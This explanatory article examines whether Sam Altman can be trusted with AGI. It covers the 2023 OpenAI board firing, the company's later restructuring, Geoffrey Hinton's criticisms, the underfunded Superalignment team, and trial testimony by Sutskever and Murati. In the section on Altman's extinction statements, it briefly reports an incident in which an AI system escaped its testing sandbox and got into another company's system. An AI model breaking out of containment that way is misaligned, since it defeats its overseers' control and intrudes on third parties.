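# Geoffrey Hinton and other AI scientists on whether Sam Altman can be trusted with AGI

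## What happened between Sam Altman and OpenAI's board in 2023?

The board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He had the job back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Geoffrey Hinton, was one of the directors who voted to remove him. Within hours of winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, Hinton told reporters he was proud that a student of his had fired Altman. The remark drew attention to a dispute among AI scientists over whether Altman can be trusted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI safely.

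Hinton, who taught at the University of Toronto, worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Sutskever did his doctorate under him. In 2012 they and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Its success led much of the field to adopt Hinton's approach. Hinton and Sutskever then went to work at Google. Sutskever left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Hinton resigned in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

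Altman came from business. He had run Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and he founded OpenAI with Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others. He took charge after Musk left in 2018 and later persuaded Microsoft to invest about $10 billion in cash and computing credits.

### A board with no shareholders to answer to

The founders thought AGI too consequential to leave to a company that must maximise returns, so they made OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015), filed in Delaware that December, describes it as a "non-stock corporation", meaning it had no shares and no owners. *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's articles, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and not to serve "the private gain of any person".

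As a charity, OpenAI could not raise enough money to build large AI systems, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which outsiders could invest for a capped return. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Investors had no say, and none of the board's six seats was for them (Fortune, 2023). The directors had a legal duty to the mission and to the public it was meant to benefit, and they were supposed to follow the mission even if doing so disappointed Microsoft.

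A simple majority of that board could dismiss the chief executive. A majority could also remove any fellow director, including the chair, without notice or a stated cause, according to *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a WIRED article that AIPressRoom copied that month. Altman used to cite the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust the company. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

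Three directors had left during 2023, which shrank the board from nine members to six and reduced the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman (who was both chair of the board and president of the company), Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre.

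### 17 to 22 November 2023

Around midday on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman over a video call that he was fired. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix and had a few minutes' warning. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove him. Brockman, the board's chair, had not known about the meeting, which Fortune (2023) found odd because a chair usually decides when a board meets. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He quit the company within hours, and three senior researchers quit too.

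The board said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in him (O'Brien, 2023). The law scholars Fan and Nguyen quote the board as adding that this lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors gave no examples. They had a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying, but did not publish it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

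Over the weekend, OpenAI's management told staff in an internal memo, quoted by Fortune (2023), that the firing was due to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, and not to the company's safety or security practices. This can't have helped the directors, who had removed a popular chief executive and would not say what he had done.

On Saturday, investors including Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati also wanted both men back. That night, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

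Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By the end of Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in firing Altman, so the decision no longer had the support of a four-member majority.

Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of that week from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, replacing Shear. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, who stayed, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers.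 Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their vote. But they did not control the computing or the staff that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft supplied the computing and was ready to take in the staff. The staff also had money at stake, because an investor was about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. In the article by Guest and Meaker, the philosopher Toby Ord responded to Altman's line from June: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

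### Who can remove Altman now

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. That December OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit, and to let that company run itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with a budget for health, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for most of a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained before OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025.

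OpenAI now has two bodies, a nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. At the conversion, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26%. Only the Foundation holds this stock, and only its own board can decide to give it up.

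The binding terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are a little weaker than OpenAI's summary suggests. The Foundation has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI is still privately held, and Altman said in September 2026 that it would not go public that year (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

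The company's directors also no longer have to put the mission before profit in every decision, as they did under the old structure. The memorandum requires them to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but in other decisions they may weigh it against shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

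Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. OpenAI's page on its structure does not give the vote required. The newsletter was summarising an analysis of the October 2025 bylaws by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. He testified as an expert for Musk in Musk v. Altman, the spring 2026 trial over Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Although Schizer testified for Altman's opponent, a voting threshold is easy to check and hard to misrepresent.

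The board has grown since then. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, to its own board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts 11 Foundation directors, all of whom also sit on the company's board except Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The company therefore has nine voting directors, Altman and eight others. A two-thirds vote of those eight requires six directors, so any three of them can keep him in office.

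The new rule probably wouldn't have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because three of the six directors at the time were not employees, and all three voted against him.

There may also be a way round the rule. If an ordinary majority of the Foundation's board is enough to replace company directors, six of its eleven members could remove those protecting Altman and appoint people who would vote against him. But they would be removing colleagues they serve with on both boards, with Altman in the room. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors in 2025, before the latest three joined, as people who "largely defer to Altman". On paper, he is somewhat harder to dismiss than he was. The larger obstacle, which the directors met in 2023 and no bylaw addresses, is that staff, investors and suppliers can make a dismissal too damaging to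 sustain.

### Four claims about Altman

People who say Altman should not be trusted with AGI may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

- He puts profit before safety. This is Hinton's complaint. The evidence lies in decisions: what OpenAI pays for, what it releases and how soon, which laws it opposes. It is hard to read, because someone who sincerely believed that selling products was the only way to fund safe AGI would make many of the same decisions.
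- He is dishonest. This is closest to the board's stated reason, and it is the easiest to test, since one can set what Altman told people against the records. Toner, for instance, testified in May 2026 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). That would be a failure to inform the board, which is a lack of candour but not a lie.
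- His character makes him unfit for the role. This is a prediction about how he would behave with more power and less scrutiny. It rests on patterns across many years and many colleagues, and so on witnesses, some of whom lost a fight with him. It also overlaps with the claim about honesty. McCauley told the court, as Piedmont Exedra reported, that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.
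- No company head should hold such power. Gadinis (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that AI safety "cannot be one man's job". The argument would stand if Altman were scrupulous in every way, and it applies equally to the heads of rival companies. Its evidence is in documents such as OpenAI's rules for releasing models, under which the final decision on whether a model is safe enough belongs to the chief executive, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, points out, although the safety committee can step in.

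The board accused Altman of a lack of candour, and a memo to staff ruled out safety practices as the cause of the firing, but Hinton praised the decision on safety grounds. A lack of candour can still be a safety problem, because directors who cannot believe their chief executive have no good way to check whether the company's products are safe. The board did not make that argument publicly in November 2023.

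## What has Hinton said about Altman, and do his reasons hold up?

Hinton's main public judgements of Altman date from October 2024, June 2025 and November 2026. He began by criticising Altman's priorities and ended by criticising his character. Public evidence supports the first criticism fairly well, mostly because of what happened to OpenAI's safety researchers. Hinton's main basis for the second is his trust in Sutskever.

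### From priorities to character

On 8 October 2024 the University of Toronto held an online press conference for its new Nobel laureate, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, who had slept for two hours, thanked his mentors and then his students, and added, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He thought he had "better leave it there", according to Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*. The university's own account of the event, *In his words*, includes the thanks to the students but not the sentence about Altman.

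When asked to elaborate, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop AGI "and ensure that it was safe", but that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". OpenAI replied that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it safely served hundreds of millions of people each week, according to *AI is having its Nobel moment*, an Associated Press story on ABC News.

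OpenAI answered a charge that Hinton had not made. He had said at the same press conference that "no one really knows whether we're going to be able to control" AI more intelligent than people. A company can neglect that problem even if the chatbot it sells today is safe to use.

Hinton was more careful in June 2025, when Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, asked him whether Altman had a good moral compass. "We'll see. I don't know Sam, so I don't want to comment on that," Hinton said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He had just said that Sutskever had a good moral compass and that Musk had none, so he was willing to judge other people's character.

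When Bartlett pressed him, Hinton said that Altman had once told an interviewer, more or less cheerfully, that AI would probably kill everyone, and now told people not to worry too much. Hinton suspected that the change was "driven by seeking after money". Bartlett asked whether it was money or power. "I shouldn't have said money," Hinton replied, and settled on some combination of the two. Since he changed his first answer so quickly, it is best read as a guess.

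By November 2026 Hinton was no longer reserved about Altman. He told City AM, a London business newspaper, that Britain's dependence on a few American AI companies was particularly dangerous "because of the character of some of the people involved", and named Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. "I wouldn't buy a used car from any of them," he said (Koopman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*).

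In the same interview, Hinton described Sutskever as a brilliant scientist with a strong moral compass who was "not so strong on political manipulation", then said, "Sam is the exact opposite." Koopman also reports, without a direct quote, that Hinton would have fired Altman too, though he joked that he would have waited until after a funding round. There is some truth in the joke, since the firing failed partly because it put a sale of employees' shares in doubt.

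Taken literally, "the exact opposite" answers the question about Altman's moral compass that Hinton had declined to answer less than a year and a half earlier. It is also a different kind of claim from the one he made in 2024, which was about priorities and which anyone can check against budgets and product launches. The used-car remark is about honesty and the remark about manipulation is about character, and neither follows from the complaint about profits. An executive might underfund safety research or fund it generously, whether or not he is honest.

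Hinton may have had more evidence by then, because several of Altman's former colleagues had testified that spring, at the Musk v. Altman trial, about his conduct. But Hinton still had no first-hand experience of working with Altman.

### What Hinton knows, and how

Hinton has lunch with Sutskever when Sutskever is in Toronto. "He doesn't talk to me about what went on at OpenAI," Hinton told Bartlett, and he said he had no inside information about it. Hinton believes Sutskever is sincerely concerned about safety, so he infers from Sutskever's departure that something was probably wrong. He said this gave "some reason to believe that there's a problem there", which seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supports.

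It is no more than that, because Sutskever's conduct was mixed. He turned against the firing within days and did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. The board he sat on had also given a lack of candour, not safety, as its reason for firing Altman.

Hinton's view of the firing also shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Sutskever's, because the two have been close for years. They set up a small company with Krizhevsky and auctioned it to Google, and Sutskever attended the party for Hinton's Nobel Prize. If Sutskever misjudged Altman, Hinton's view of the firing would probably be wrong in the same way.

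Hinton's scientific expertise helps him judge how hard it may be to control AI smarter than people, and what resources research on the problem needs. But it gives him no special insight into why Altman says what he says.

Hinton also worked for ten years at Google, which competes with OpenAI. The Associated Press observed in 2024 that he "stops short of criticizing his former employer". He left Google mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, but he told Bartlett that people at big companies censor themselves and that he timed his departure so he could speak freely.

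He also told Bartlett that Google had "behaved very responsibly" by not releasing its early chatbots. He immediately added that Google had possibly held back to protect its reputation, whereas OpenAI had no reputation to lose and could take the gamble. This looks like a slight double standard, because he credits Google for caution that may have been self-interested but suspects a bad motive when Altman sounds reassuring.

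If Hinton is biased toward Google, the bias has limits. In the same conversation he attacked YouTube, which Google owns, for showing people ever more extreme material because it brings in clicks and advertising. In November 2026 he said that Anthropic, the rival founded by former OpenAI staff, "worries more about safety than the other companies" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). That ranks Google below Anthropic on concern for safety too, and suggests that he sees real differences between the companies and isn't simply hostile to all of them.

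### The computing power promised to safety research

At the Nobel press conference, Hinton said that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities that safety researchers need. To test whether a method of control works on a large AI model, researchers have to train and run large models, which takes thousands of expensive chips. The amount of computing a company gives its safety researchers is therefore a reasonable measure of its priorities, and in OpenAI's case it can be compared with a public promise.

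OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The team was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the same period.

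The team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to 20%. Its ordinary quarterly allocation was far smaller, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds.

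The promise was looser than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later acquire. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to count it. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have had to provide only a little over 4% by the time it closed the team, so falling far short of 20% by then did not in itself break the promise. OpenAI had also pledged the computing to the problem, not to the team alone, and expected "many teams to contribute".

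These ambiguities matter less because OpenAI closed the team with more than three years left, so it could not have delivered most of the computing later. The refusals are also hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI called the work critical to its mission.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, but Leike put his name to a similar account. In posts on 17 May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He also wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging the remaining staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Fortune, 2024). Eleven days later he joined Anthropic, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). His new job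 gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but several other people confirmed the shortage he described.

In a joint reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing the models OpenAI was then developing much more than theoretical work on controlling future ones.

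This defence is stronger than it may look. If Altman believed that safety research on current models was more useful, he was choosing one kind of safety work over another, not profit over safety. But OpenAI's announcement ten months earlier had taken the opposite view, saying that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" and that the field needed new breakthroughs. Neither man seems to have explained what had changed.

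Hinton remembered this roughly right. He told Bartlett that he didn't know "the precise details", but was fairly sure that OpenAI had promised safety research a significant fraction of its computing and then reduced it. Kahn's account is worse for OpenAI, because in it the company never provided that fraction at all.

It is less clear how much Altman is to blame. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Murati was among those who helped make the decisions. Five said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, and another said it had existed from the start. None of this shows that Altman himself turned down a request. But he was chief executive when OpenAI made the promise and when it closed the team, and he could have overruled the people below him. This episode is the best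 evidence for what Hinton said in 2024.

### What Altman has said about extinction

Hinton's complaint that Altman has toned down his warnings is harder to check, because he gave Bartlett no dates or exact words. He admitted that his version of the earlier remark was "not exactly what he said". But some of Altman's statements do have dates.

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New Atlantis quoted the statement that year and also described Altman as optimistic about aligning AI with human wishes. That July, OpenAI warned in its Superalignment announcement of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", though Leike and Sutskever wrote it, not Altman.

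In September 2026 Altman said that AI had reached "a point on the curve with great potential and real risk" and promised that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there" (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

"Real risk" is vaguer than "extinction", but using the phrase is not the same as telling people not to worry. In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it. He said the company's biggest wake-up call was an incident in which an AI system escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing it, and got into another company's system. Hinton's description of what Altman was saying in mid-2025, whether or not it was accurate then, does not fit what Altman said fifteen months later.

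Even if Altman's tone did soften for a while, Hinton's explanation for it would still be a guess. Altman might have wanted to reassure investors and customers. He might also have become less worried after watching hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without a catastrophe. If money explained his tone, one might expect him to sound more reassuring as OpenAI grew, yet by September 2026 he was talking about pausing. But after a public accident of that kind, sounding reassuring would have been bad for business too. Hinton would need to know Altman's private views to tell these explanations apart, and he does not.

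### The turn to profit

Hinton acted on this complaint in December 2024, when he backed a court brief by Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for responsible AI. Encode wanted the judge in Musk v. Altman to block OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In a statement that Encode (2024) published, Hinton said OpenAI had begun as "an explicitly safety-focused non-profit" and had received tax and other benefits for being one. He said that "allowing it to tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send other AI developers a very bad message.

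Hinton's stated reason for taking Musk's side was that an organisation should keep the promises that earned it public benefits. That reason would apply no matter who ran OpenAI, and he did not mention Altman. He was not acting out of sympathy for Musk, given what he told Bartlett six months later about Musk's moral compass.

In April 2025 he signed the open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. More than 30 people signed it, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several former OpenAI employees, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. That August he joined more than 100 people in another letter, which called on OpenAI to be more open about the restructuring, as Encode (2025) announced.

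The plan is evidence about OpenAI's priorities because the company proposed to drop both its duty to put the mission before investors and the nonprofit's power to enforce that duty. Leaders who put safety first would presumably have been reluctant to give up that protection.

OpenAI responded in April 2025 that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its business would have "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The comparison of structures is accurate, but it doesn't address Hinton's objection, because Anthropic did not start as a charity and then ask to be released from its obligations.

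Altman gave a stronger answer in court in May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported his testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If he is right, the turn to profit doesn't reveal his priorities, since someone who cared only about safety would have needed the money too. OpenAI's history partly supports him, since donations had already proved too small by 2019.

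The need for money explains why OpenAI wanted to sell shares on ordinary terms, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the nonprofit had to lose control. The nonprofit kept control in the final deal and investors still took their shares, so the first proposal seems to have offered them more than they required. Altman can't take much credit for the better outcome, because the attorneys general had to bargain for it.

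His argument also assumes that OpenAI has to be the one to build AGI. The signatories of the April letter disputed this directly, writing in the text that Not For Private Gain published that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." The mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer and start assisting it if that was the safest course, and Encode cited this promise in its brief. People who take the charter seriously will not accept that OpenAI must raise whatever it takes to stay in front, but those who think less careful companies will otherwise build AGI first probably will, and on that view Altman's defence is quite a good one.

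Decisions in which safety requires OpenAI to give up money or time are more informative than the conversion, because in them the two motives conflict. OpenAI's refusals to give the Superalignment team computing power count against Altman on this test. There is now some evidence in his favour. In September 2026 Fortune summarised his position as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, and reported that the company had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. A pause is expensive for a company in a race, so it is stronger evidence than a statement. But it came after one of OpenAI's systems had broken into another company's, when carrying on as before would have been difficult to defend.

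## What have scientists who worked with Altman said about his honesty?

Hinton has never worked with Altman, so he relies largely on Sutskever, who worked with Altman for eight years, for his view of Altman's character. Sutskever accused Altman of lying, first in a confidential memo to the board and later under oath. Mira Murati, an engineer and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has given similar testimony. Both also supported Altman's return in 2023 and now run their own AI companies. Together they make a good case that Altman told colleagues things that were contradictory or untrue, though it is less clear that he meant to deceive anyone.

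### The Sutskever memo

On 1 October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit. He said that by November 2023 he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. It hadn't seemed feasible while most directors were plainly on Altman's side, but then several directors left. Sutskever talked to the three outside directors about Altman's conduct, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. That request led to the 52-page memo. The online forum LessWrong hosts a partial text, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

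On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

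Much of the memo was second-hand. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. She was also the source of the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap, and he didn't speak to several other colleagues he had named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

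Some of Sutskever's evidence was firsthand. He testified that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he saw this as lying, but his own lawyer cut off the questioning before he answered. The memo also covered an older dispute, in which Dario Amodei, then a vice president of research, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. That complaint is about evasiveness, and calling it an accusation of lying would overstate it.

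In the deposition, Sutskever was asked whether Altman had wanted a model called GPT-4 Turbo to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. Sutskever had once thought he knew, but now realised he hadn't. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But he did not withdraw the accusation, and when the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

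### Sutskever at the trial

Sutskever repeated the charge in court on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year, but a CNN report carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) says he did so for months. The deposition suggests that he thought about Altman's removal for a year and spent less time putting the evidence together.

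He also told the court that behaviour like Altman's was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. The board did not publicly make this connection between honesty and safety in 2023.

Sutskever signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return and publicly regretted his part in the firing. In court, he attributed his change of side to the danger to the company, not to a new view of Altman's honesty. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, as quoted in Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

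The accusation is more believable because it went against Sutskever's financial interests. *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Heath, 2026) reports that he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to fire Altman. He told the court that his stake had since grown to about $7 billion. Musk was asking for $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, so evidence that helped Musk could have cost Sutskever a lot of money. Sutskever also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

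He also had reasons to be hard on Altman. His company, Safe Superintelligence, last valued at $32 billion, is a rival of OpenAI, but that can't explain his memo because he wrote it before he had a company. A personal grievance could explain it, since he listed himself in the memo among the people Altman had undermined.

### What Murati saw for herself

Murati's evidence is short but important, because much of the memo came from her. The court played her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She said Altman would tell one colleague one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

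In one example, Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026).

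This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode from the memo. If so, Murati's testimony provides the firsthand account that the memo lacked, since Altman spoke to her directly. But Sutskever's account would then not independently corroborate hers. Altman could also have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon could have told him and Murati different things. Kwon's own account would help settle this. It is still the most serious specific allegation of the trial, because Altman is accused of making a false statement about a safety check.

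Murati co-founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, so she has a competitor's reason to damage Altman. She had no such company in 2023, when she gave Sutskever the screenshots. She still stood to gain from Altman's removal, since the board made her interim chief executive, but she spent the weekend after he was fired trying to bring him back.

She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay in charge and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This seems to conflict a little with Sutskever's testimony that he and she had discussed removing Altman. Perhaps she wanted the board to deal with Altman's behaviour but did not expect it to fire him that Friday. Her mixed evidence is more persuasive than a wholly hostile account would have been.

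Murati and Sutskever had also doubted that Altman was the right person to lead the company to AGI. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, quotes an Atlantic article by Karen Hao, which reports that Murati told staff in 2023 she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". These are judgements about Altman's fitness to lead, and someone could share them while thinking him completely truthful.

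### Amodei's complaints

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Amodei and Sutskever, among others. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", but it does not describe any particular deception that Amodei recorded. Nolan reports, citing Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that Amodei and his sister Daniela had called Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

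Those are strong words, but hard to weigh without knowing what Altman did. Amodei's complaints are useful mainly because he left three years before the firing. If several people fell out with Altman over similar behaviour at different times, a single misunderstanding is less likely to explain it.

As the head of a rival company, Amodei also has much to gain if Altman is disgraced. On the weekend after the firing, Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger in which they would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who was on a call about it, remembered both Amodeis being there and Anthropic "expressing their excitement". He didn't know which side had approached the other. He opposed the merger, the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Amodei's memos seem to date from his time at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry doesn't explain them, but his fight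 over who would run research might.

### The staff and scientists who backed Altman

Far more of Altman's colleagues supported him. Over 90% of the staff, including Murati, demanded his return, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The three researchers who had resigned on the night of the firing, Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, came back when he did.

Pachocki's reaction complicates the accusers' case. He was the other person involved in the episode Sutskever knew best, and if Altman did tell the two of them conflicting things, Pachocki had as much reason as Sutskever to resent it. Instead, he resigned in protest at Altman's removal. He may have minded less, and he also benefited from the outcome, since he now has Sutskever's old job as chief scientist.

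The letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty, because hardly any of its signers knew what he was accused of. Within OpenAI, Sutskever had shown the memo only to the outside directors and probably Murati. People could evidently sign the letter while believing the charge, since Sutskever and Murati both signed it and both later testified that Altman had been dishonest.

The firing had put the share sale in doubt, and employees also had reason to worry about what the board would do next. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in effect, that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her, and her reply was likely to alarm anyone who had spent years building the company.

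Still, the letter counts against the broader charge that Altman was intolerable to work for, because several hundred people were ready to follow him to Microsoft. But most of them probably had few dealings with him, and the complaints come from executives and directors who dealt with him often.

### The independent review

OpenAI usually answers the accusations by saying that an independent review has already examined them. Two new directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. Sutskever was among those they interviewed.

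The review attributed the firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the old board (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him*, 2024). It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as reasons. It found that the board had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Gerut, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

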